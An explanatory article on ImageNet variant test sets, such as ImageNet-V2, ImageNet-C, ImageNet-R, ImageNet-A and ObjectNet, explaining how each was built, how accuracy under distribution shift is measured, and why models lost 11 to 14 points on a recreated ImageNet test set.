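# ImageNet variants and what they showed about accuracy under distribution shift

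## What does it mean to test an image classifier under distribution shift?

ImageNet variants are extra test sets for image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers built them to find out whether a classifier that scores well on the standard ImageNet test stays accurate on pictures that differ from that test, such as newly collected photographs, sketches, cartoons, and photographs with artificial noise. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is tested on. Such shift is normal in practice. A program that sorts wildlife photographs will process pictures from cameras in new places, and a program that spots tumours will run in hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

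A training procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of an image classifier, now nearly always a neural network, until its outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of pictures. For a new picture, the trained model computes a score for every possible label, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

### The ImageNet task

The full ImageNet collection holds about 14 million pictures sorted under 21,841 concepts, but "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to a smaller task that began as a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how that task was built. It has 1,000 classes, some of them very specific (120 are breeds of dog). There are 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, with exactly 50 per class. The organisers kept the labels of a further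 100,000 test images hidden, so most papers give accuracy on the validation images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) follows the usual convention of using "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet.

To collect images for each ImageNet class, the organisers sent the class's names to several image search engines, then repeated the queries in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, marked the images that showed the object. The organisers kept an image only if a convincing majority of workers agreed. The training and validation images came from this same procedure, so both sets consist of web photographs in which several people recognised the labelled object, such as a whippet.

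Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label matches the assigned label. A model that gets 41,450 of the 50,000 validation images right has a top-1 accuracy of 82.9%. The measure is a little unfair because each image has only one label but may show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where "apple" counts as a mistake. Their competition therefore also used top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the assigned label is among the model's five best guesses. They found that both measures ranked the competing entries in the same order. Work on the variants mostly uses top-1.

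### In distribution and out of distribution

A distribution here is the process that produces the images and their labels. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) calls the process behind the training data "in-distribution" and any other process used for testing "out-of-distribution". A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on new images from the training process, which for ImageNet models means the validation set. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on a test set produced by a different process. For example, *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows a photograph of a king penguin from the validation set and a cartoon king penguin from ImageNet-R, a variant made of artistic and other non-photographic renditions. The correct label is the same for both images, and only their appearance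 differs.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates synthetic shifts from natural ones, a distinction that most later work follows. A shift is synthetic if someone modifies existing images to test robustness, for example by adding random noise to the pixels of the penguin photograph or overlaying simulated snow. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to make a classifier fail, are also synthetic. A shift is natural if the test set uses unmodified images that somebody collected differently, such as new penguin photographs from another set of searches, or the cartoon, which nobody altered after finding it. With a synthetic shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can control how much. Natural shifts are closer to what a deployed system will encounter, but it is much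 harder to identify what changed. Researchers still use both kinds. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a study of models that pair images with text, uses ImageNet as its in-distribution test and four natural variants of it as its shifted tests.

Natural shifts can cost a great deal. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, gathered ten datasets where the shift comes straight from an application. In one of them the model has to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. After training on slides from a few hospitals, a standard model averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from those same hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital it had no training data from. In the WILDS camera-trap task, where the model names the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, the score fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the cameras were new. (That score is macro F1, which combines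 missed animals with false alarms and weights rare species the same as common ones.)

Many models are also trained in two stages. They are pre-trained, usually on a large general dataset, and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on data from the specific task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, took 19 network designs pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on several datasets, including 14,071 camera-trap photographs of 15 kinds of animal. They distinguish this from an ordinary OOD test, in which the model gets no new examples and has to apply its old classes to a new kind of picture. Fine-tuning gives the model labelled examples from the new task, and the list of classes usually changes. The two can also be combined. For example, a model may be pre-trained on a billion Instagram pictures, fine-tuned on ImageNet, and then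 tested on the ImageNet variants with no further training.

### What one score supports

Suppose a model scores 80% on the validation set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what it takes to turn that into a claim about anything beyond those 50,000 images. The images have to be independent of the model, they have to be independent random draws from one distribution, and there have to be enough of them. If all that holds, the model should get about 80% on more images from the same process. Camera traps, hospital slides and cartoons come from other processes, and extending the claim to them takes separate evidence. (The independence condition is shaky for ImageNet anyway, because researchers spent years choosing designs partly by how well they did on these very images.)

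Theory does not fill the gap. Miller and colleagues recall the classical guarantee, which has the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′).

Here acc_D(f) is the accuracy of model f on the training distribution D, acc_D′(f) is its accuracy on the new distribution D′, and d is a distance between D and D′, such as the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 50% to 100%. Photographs and pencil sketches hardly overlap, so their distance is close to 1 and almost any OOD accuracy satisfies the inequality.

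A model's drop in accuracy from one test set to another can overstate the effect of distribution shift, because the second set may be harder. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that finds heads of wheat, trained on pictures of fields in Europe and tested on pictures of fields in North America. If heads grow more densely in the North American fields, they are harder to pick out, and even a model trained entirely on those fields would do badly there. To account for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture of both kinds of field and tested it on the same North American pictures. It scored 63.3, compared with 49.6 for the Europe-trained model, so most of the drop does come from the mismatch between training and test fields. The hospital comparison above has no such control, and neither do most ImageNet comparisons, which compare accuracy on one collection of pictures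 with accuracy on another. Taori and colleagues partly address this by using only natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, reasoning that an ideal classifier should get a correctly labeled picture right.

### Why run hundreds of models

Taori and colleagues give an example of how little testing one or two models can settle about robustness. Model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and model A's fell by only 5, so it is unclear which is more robust.

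Which model is more robust depends on how other models perform. Suppose that among fifty ordinary classifiers, those with about 80% accuracy on the original test get about 66% on the shifted test, and those with about 90% get about 80%. Model A is then nine points better than its peers, and model B is four points worse than its own. With different peers, the verdict could flip. The same issue arises when a new training method is reported to raise accuracy on, say, sketches. The method may have made the model more robust to sketches in particular, or it may have produced a model that is better on everything, in which case a new network design with no thought for robustness would have given the same gain. Only a comparison with many other models at the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy can distinguish these possibilities.

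Testing many models also shows whether their ranking holds. A user can rely on ImageNet scores to choose a model only if the best model on the original test is also the best on the shifted one, though its accuracy there may still differ. Testing many models also shows whether the drop in accuracy shrinks or grows as models improve, which is evidence about its cause. Recht and colleagues reason that if years of tuning had fitted models to the validation images, the newest and most heavily tuned models should lose the most accuracy on new images. Testing a single model can't distinguish that explanation from the new images simply being harder for every model.

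In the standard procedure described by Miller and colleagues, researchers train many different models on the same distribution, run each on both test sets, and make a scatter plot of in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy. A fixed collection of such models and test sets is called a testbed. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for theirs, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks.

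### How much is luck

Any test set is a sample, and a model may get lucky with it. The usual estimate of the margin is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test images. The factor 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if one drew many such test sets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 10,000 images that makes 1.96 × √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.0098, or just under one percentage point. At other accuracies it is smaller.

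| Test images | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 (ImageNet validation set) | ±0.4 points | ±0.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±0.8 points |
| 1,109 (a small set of video frames in the tests of Taori and colleagues) | ±2.9 points | ±2.4 points |
| 50 (one class of the validation set) | ±14 points | ±11 points |

Recht and colleagues use a slightly different confidence interval for their new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, and also find a margin of error of at most one percentage point either way. Even at 99.99% confidence, the margin is at most two points. Of the models they tested, the one with the highest accuracy on the original test set scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new images, with an interval of 71.3% to 73.1% for the second score. That gap is too large to be explained by chance in which images were sampled.

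Comparisons between two models are more precise than these margins suggest, provided both run on the same images. *Cold Case* (2019), a study of the handwritten-digit benchmark MNIST, argues that only the images on which exactly one model is right can tell the two apart. Suppose there are 200 such images out of 10,000, and model A is right on 130 of them and model B on the other 70. The difference is 60 images, or 0.6 points, which is smaller than a margin of 0.8. But if the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that was right on each of those 200 images, and the difference would stay within about 28 images 95% of the time, so a difference of 60 is strong evidence that model A is better.

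These margins account only for the randomness in which images were sampled. Wrong labels or a different method of collecting images can change a score by any amount without widening the interval. The margins also don't account for variation between training runs. In the hospital task, Koh and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times, and accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs.

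### Three findings to examine

Nearly every model loses accuracy on the natural variants, often far more than sampling error can explain. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set to match the original as closely as they could, and models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it.

The losses are also regular. In the scatter plots, models of very different designs fall close to one line, so accuracy on the original test predicts accuracy on many of the shifted ones. Few of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues ran are far above the line. The ranking of models can stay the same even when the data changes drastically. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it, retrained the well-known network designs on it from scratch, and found that they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

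Gains in ImageNet accuracy carry over unevenly to tasks less similar to it. Fang and colleagues found that on four of their six practical datasets, including ones for melanoma detection and cassava leaf disease, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among the better models was associated with at most about 0.05 points on the task, even after fine-tuning. On a fifth, which contains microscope images of human proteins, it was associated with 0.29 points. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 more recent models on nine ecology tasks and found that ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variance in their scores.

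## How were the ImageNet variants built, and what does each one test?

An ImageNet variant has to use labels that an ImageNet classifier can already give, so that existing models can be tested on it without further training. The images can come from anywhere, but their source affects what a low score means. Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible in ImageNet-V2, their new version of the validation set. Other variants differ from ImageNet on purpose. They use damaged copies of the existing images, drawings found by searching the web, photographs that people were paid to take of household objects at odd angles, or only photographs that a classifier got wrong.

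### Altered images

The easiest way to get a new test set is to alter an old one, because the labels stay valid and nobody has to collect new images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through 15 programs that imitate common kinds of damage. Three add noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. Four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of every image, or 3.75 million in all. Hendrycks and Dietterich randomized the corruptions where they could, so that no two images get the same fog.

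They discourage training on these corruptions, because the point is to see how a network copes with damage that it has never met. (Earlier work had found that a network trained on one type of blur does not learn to handle the others.)

Scoring takes some care, because fog hides an object much more than a change in brightness does, and a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, on the same images. For a network f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

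CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)],

where E(f, c, s) is the share of images that f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. Here is an example for fog, with invented numbers:

| Severity of fog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
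| Errors of network f (%) | 25 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 255 |
| Errors of AlexNet (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |

The corruption error is 255 / 350, or 72.9%. AlexNet always scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the standard model in much of this work, had an mCE of 76.7, with corruption errors of 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur. An mCE of 76.7 means that ResNet-50 made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the corrupted images wrong.

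But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on undamaged images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so a lower mCE does not show that it loses less accuracy when images are damaged. This is the same problem as with models A and B. To address it, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from each of its five error rates before dividing. Suppose that network f in the example has ResNet-50's clean error. Its sum drops to 255 − 5 × 23.9 = 135.5, AlexNet's drops to 350 − 5 × 43.5 = 132.5, and the ratio is now 102%. Network f gets many more foggy images right than AlexNet but loses slightly more accuracy to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same with real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, the mCE fell a good deal, but the relative mCE did not improve.

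The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, in which an image slowly tilts, brightens or slides sideways over about 30 frames. The score is how often the predicted label changes from one frame to the next, whether or not the label is correct.

Stylized-ImageNet repaints every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the images with style transfer, in which a neural network repaints one image in the manner of another. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the usual design for image classifiers.) A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs had the right class among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary validation images but only 16.4% of the repainted ones.

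Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images too, which allows a control like the one for the wheat fields. The same network design, trained on repainted images, reached 79.0% on the repainted test. So about 14 of the 76 points lost reflect pictures that are harder even for a network trained on them, and the other 63 or so reflect the mismatch between training and test. They also checked that the repainting had removed local texture. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels got 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, but just 10.0% on the repainted version after training on it. (The set's main use in the paper was to study whether networks go by texture or by shape.)

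### Sketches, cartoons and toys

ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, which lack the colour and texture of photographs without any editing by software. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, to test a training method that discourages networks from relying on small patches of an image. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, fetched 100 images per class, and deleted by hand the irrelevant ones and those of similar but different classes. The finished set is the same size as the ImageNet validation set, with 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

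Some ImageNet-Sketch classes had fewer than 50 drawings left after cleaning and were filled out with flipped and rotated copies. The set therefore has fewer than 50,000 independent drawings, and its margin of error is somewhat wider than its size suggests. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the images correctly, compared with 56.5% of ordinary validation images by Hendrycks and Dietterich's count, a drop of about 44 points. Some of its errors are understandable, such as classifying an Afghan hound as a mop and a stethoscope as a hook.

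*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 classes. The original ImageNet instructions had told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". To find renditions, the researchers searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo", "plush object" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students then checked every label.

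In choosing the 200 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues left out those that already had many renditions in ImageNet (such as triceratops, which cannot be photographed alive) and those that artists rarely depict, such as radiators. They also avoided pairs that would look the same in a cartoon, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 36.1% of the renditions.

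ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates, some entirely black images, and the class "pirate ship", for which the original search had collected images of the wrong thing. Because the two sets share images, they are not fully independent tests.

### Staged photographs

Photographs on the web usually show objects in typical poses and settings, such as a chair upright in a room, seen from the front. A classifier trained on them can do well on a test set also gathered from the web largely by learning which backgrounds and poses go with each object. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to test classifiers on images where these associations don't help. They paid crowd workers to take new photographs at home, telling each worker which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to stand. A program picked the rotation, background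 and viewpoint at random, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom, seen from above.

ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes. Only the 18,574 images in the 113 classes that match ImageNet classes can directly test an ImageNet classifier. On those images, six well-known networks, from AlexNet to the strongest of 2018, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet without a training set, and its licence forbids updating any model's parameters on the images, for any reason. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which users must remove just before testing. The border identifies ObjectNet pictures if they leak into a later training collection. A popular dataset of bird photographs had already been found to overlap with ImageNet.

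Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that a good part of the 40 to 45 point drop on ObjectNet comes from the test procedure rather than from odd poses and backgrounds. ImageNet pictures mostly show one object close up. ObjectNet pictures are snapshots of rooms, often with several objects in them, and Barbu and colleagues ran the classifiers on the whole scene. A model that answers "lamp" for a picture of a teapot next to a lamp is marked wrong, though it may have recognised the lamp correctly.

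Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images and ran the classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the originally published results. When he ran both conditions with his own code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole scenes. His whole-scene scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over several altered copies of each test image. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Borji calculated that adding 25 points to the best published results would still not close the gap with ImageNet.

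Whether this counts as a flaw in ObjectNet is debatable. Scores on the boxed objects are the fairer measure of whether a model recognises objects in unfamiliar poses. But a person drew those boxes, and a program in use would have to find the object by itself, so whole-scene scores are the fairer measure of how well an ImageNet classifier does on phone photos of everyday scenes. Two other limits are harder to dispute. Borji looked through the images and judged many of them hard even for people. The objects are also all things that crowd workers have at home and can safely move around, so there are no animals or vehicles.

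### Photographs that fooled a classifier

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs, selected because a classifier failed on them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, borrowed the name from adversarial examples, but nobody edited these images. The procedure had four steps:

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, and downloaded large numbers of pictures from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife.
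2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten different crops of each picture. If a network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they deleted the picture.
3. They thinned out the repetitive mistakes, so that any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, appeared at most 15 times.
4. They went through what was left by hand and kept clear pictures showing only one of the classes.

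The ResNet-50 filter cut the 81,413 downloaded dragonfly photographs to 8,925, and later steps cut them to 1,452 and then 80. The complete set has 7,500 images.

Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. Ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and the graduate students who made the set got an estimated 90% on ImageNet-A itself. A ResNet-50 was expected to score low because ResNet-50s were used to filter the images. But DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used in the filtering, also scored around 2%. A small vision transformer, which processes images quite differently, reached 19.0%. So many kinds of network do poorly on these images. While sorting the images, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird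 feeders with hummingbirds.

A ResNet-50 does fairly well on wildlife photographs in general, and its 2% on ImageNet-A reflects how the images were selected. The first filter removed about 89% of the dragonfly photographs because the ResNet-50s got them right or nearly right. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) also object, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, that the set has a strong selection bias and depends on one family of models. The filter also bends the trend line at ResNet-50's accuracy.

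A companion set, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence even though they show things outside the 1,000 classes. It tests whether a model can detect images that fit none of its labels, so its results are not comparable with those of the other variants.

### Video frames

ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust test whether a classifier gives the same label to video frames a fraction of a second apart, as it should, since the frames look the same to a person. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) introduced both test sets in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* and built them from existing collections of labelled video, using YouTube clips for YTBB-Robust. They picked one frame at random from each video, called the anchor, and took the ten frames before it and the ten after.

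Neighbouring frames are not always alike, because cameras jerk and animals run. Four expert annotators therefore compared each neighbour with its anchor, 71,660 pairs in all, and discarded a pair if the object had moved a lot, the background or the blur had changed, or the label was wrong. They kept about 81% of the pairs. They also had to add missing labels to 41% of the accepted YouTube anchors, since the source had given each frame just one. ImageNet-Vid-Robust ended up with 1,109 anchors in 30 classes, and YTBB-Robust with 2,030 in 22. (Taori and colleagues, who used both sets later, count 2,530 images and 24 classes for YTBB-Robust.)

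The score, pm-k accuracy (for "plus or minus k frames"), is

acc_pm-k = 1 − (1/N) × Σ_i max_b L(f(b), y_i),

where i runs over the N anchors, b runs over the accepted frames within k frames of anchor i, y_i is the correct label, and L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. One wrong answer anywhere in the neighbourhood makes the whole neighbourhood count as wrong. With k = 10, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet went from 67.5% on the anchors to 52.5% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and from 57.0% to 43.8% on YTBB-Robust.

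This is a harsh measure. A model that got each of 20 frames right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Errors on neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the real drops are much smaller, but the comparison shows how much the choice of score matters. Gu and colleagues measured the same thing on YouTube clips with a milder score and no human review, and found a loss of only about 3 points for the best classifiers. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the score. Their human review reduced the drop for a ResNet-152 by 1.8 points on one set and 1.1 on the other.

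The anchors are stills from videos, so they differ from the web photographs in the validation set. Taori and colleagues therefore used each video set for two comparisons, one between the anchors and ImageNet photographs and one between each anchor and its worst neighbour.

### Matching the classes

Accuracy on two tests should be compared over the same classes. A standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% of the validation images right over all 1,000 classes, but 92.1% over the 200 classes used in ImageNet-R, which leave out the hard distinctions between similar dogs. It gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R's renditions, a drop of 56 points from its validation accuracy on those 200 classes. Comparing 36.1% with the 1,000-class score would give a drop of only 40 points.

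Some variants cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a fair comparison uses only the original validation images from the same classes. That leaves 10,000 images for a 200-class variant and 5,650 for ObjectNet's 113 shared classes. Restricting the classes does not always make the original test easier. For example, Barbu and colleagues report that the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both have 200 classes, but their classes were chosen by different criteria, so each needs its own subset of the validation images.

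Researchers also have to decide whether the model may still answer with one of the other 800 classes. Ignoring its scores for those classes and taking the highest of the remaining 200 makes the task easier. Either rule is defensible as long as researchers apply the same one to both tests.

The video sets also need a mapping from ImageNet's classes, because their labels are broader. Shankar and colleagues used WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet took its classes, to assign 293 ImageNet classes to the 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, so a prediction of "grey fox" counts as "fox". The mapping is rougher for YTBB-Robust, which Taori and colleagues suspect is one reason its results are noisier.

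The table gives the first reported results for each variant. Where a variant covers only some ImageNet classes, the comparison uses only those classes. Scores are top-1 accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet photographs | First reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | ResNet-50: mCE 76.7 |
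| Stylized-ImageNet | All of ImageNet, repainted | 1,000 | Texture and colour of a random painting | ResNet-50, top-5: 92.9% → 16.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings | AlexNet: 56.5% → 12.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and so on | ResNet-50: 92.1% → 36.1% |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 (18,574 usable) | 313 (113 shared) | Random rotation, background and viewpoint | Six networks: 40 to 45 points lower |
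| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only pictures that ResNet-50s got wrong | ResNet-50: about 90% → 2.2% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 anchors | 30 | Worst of up to 20 neighbouring video frames | ResNet-50: 67.5% → 52.5% |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,030 anchors | 22 | The same, for YouTube clips | ResNet-50: 57.0% → 43.8% |

The drops in the last column do not rank the sets by difficulty, since the models and the scores differ from row to row.

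### Which sets are in use in 2026

Five of the variants are still standard. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* tests more than 20 methods on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R for natural shifts, and on ImageNet-C for corruptions. It leaves out ObjectNet, Stylized-ImageNet and the video sets. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also measures its method's gains on ImageNet variants.

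Class matching is still easy to neglect. In the 2026 comparison of adaptation methods, a version of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, scores 66.7% on the original ImageNet test and 74.0% on ImageNet-R. The first score covers all 1,000 classes and the second only 200 that are easy to tell apart, so the two scores don't show that CLIP is better at cartoons than at photographs. The comparison also reports a drop of 9.5 points from 66.7% to 57.2%, its average over the four natural variants. Two of those variants have just 200 classes, so the drop with matched classes is almost certainly larger.

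Djolonga and colleagues tested how much information each robustness measure adds to ImageNet accuracy. They ran 39 models from 12 families on 23 measures and checked whether a simple classifier could predict a model's family from its scores. Most measures improved the predictions only a little over ImageNet accuracy alone. Measures based on newly collected images or video helped most, and those made by altering ImageNet pictures helped least. The result depends on which 39 models they picked, but it suggests that researchers would learn less from adding another kind of noise than from a new source of photographs.

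Several later sets address specific gaps in the older ones. Real Blurry Images, from the same paper as ImageNet-R, has 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and models' results on it track their results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur. SI-SCORE, by Djolonga and colleagues, is a synthetic set that varies an object's size, position and rotation separately. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) provides hard pictures selected without using a model, and includes everyday categories, such as cows, that the ImageNet classes lack. LAION-C is a newer set of corruptions for models trained on web images.

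## Why did models lose 11 to 14 points on a new copy of the ImageNet test set?

If the new images in ImageNet-V2 had come from exactly the same distribution as the validation set, any drop in accuracy beyond sampling error would have meant that researchers had overfitted their models to the old images. This can happen without cheating. A team might train twenty versions of a network, test them all on the 50,000 validation images and publish the best one, whose lead is partly luck on those particular images. Recht and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the progress on ImageNet was due to this kind of luck.

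### Making the copy

Recht and colleagues recreated the validation set rather than the training set, partly because nearly all validation images came from one source, Flickr. They searched Flickr separately for each name of each class, requesting up to 100 images per class. They covered the year after July 2012, when the ImageNet data came out, because searching the original years might have turned up only what the ImageNet team had left behind, along with near-copies of the old images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might depend on a model trained on ImageNet, and so favour pictures that such models recognise. For classes that ran short, they added a second year, other wordings and other languages. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

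Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 images for one class, with a definition and a link to a Wikipedia article, and ticked the images that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Images of African elephants usually score between 0.8 and 1.0, while the original images of the class "nail" score much lower because many workers took the word to mean fingernails. Recht and colleagues hid a few original validation images in every grid so that the same workers would judge original and new images.

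The ImageNet team never published the exact number of votes an image needed, and the workers who voted from 2010 to 2012 were no longer available. Recht and colleagues therefore matched selection frequencies instead. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bins by frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that bin.

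Finally, the researchers looked through the whole set themselves and replaced wrong images, near-duplicates and oddities. In one round, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. They completed 33 rounds before running any model on the set. The final images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the original ones, so they seemed, if anything, slightly easier.

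### Lower scores, same order

Every model did worse on the new images. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and a 152-layer ResNet's fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, between the winning scores of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competitions, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old set came third on the new one and the fourth best came first, but their new scores were equal to a tenth of a point. The 152-layer ResNet was 21st on both lists and AlexNet 64th on both. Recht and colleagues fitted a line through the scores:

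new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19. The line predicts a loss of 13.6 points for a model with 60% on the original set and 11.4 points for one with 80%, so better models lose less. (The fit improves further if the accuracy scale is stretched near its ends, and why there should be a line at all is a separate question.)

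Accuracy on the two sets is also closely correlated for more recent models. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models that learn from images without labels and found a correlation of 0.99 between their ImageNet and V2 accuracy. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was only about 0.6 for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

### Overfitting, harder images or chance

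Let S be the old test set and D the process that produced it, and let S′ and D′ be the new set and its process. Recht and colleagues split a model's drop into three parts, written here in accuracies:

acc_S − acc_S′ = (acc_S − acc_D) + (acc_D − acc_D′) + (acc_D′ − acc_S′).

The term acc_S − acc_D is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old images has inflated the score. The distribution gap, acc_D − acc_D′, is the accuracy the model loses because the new process produces harder images. The remaining term, acc_D′ − acc_S′, is sampling error in the new set. It reflects only chance, since the new images were not used to build or tune any model, and it is about one point with 10,000 images.

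Nobody can measure acc_D or acc_D′, so the evidence comes from comparing older models with newer, more heavily tuned ones. If a newer model gained ten points on the old test and three of them came from overfitting to those images, it would gain only about seven on new images, and the slope of the line would be 0.7. In fact, a gain of ten points on the old test went with a gain of about eleven on the new one. Growing overfitting would have made the gain on the new test smaller, and the fact that it was larger is the main reason Recht and colleagues blame the distribution gap.

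They also tested more directly whether years of tuning had given models a large advantage specific to the validation images. If it had, accuracy should have been lower on other ImageNet images. Five times, they moved the validation images into the training data, held out a different set of 50,000 training images, and trained a ResNet-50. Its top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on V2. The test isn't conclusive, because researchers also tune their settings to fit the training images well, and those images came from other search engines as well as Flickr.

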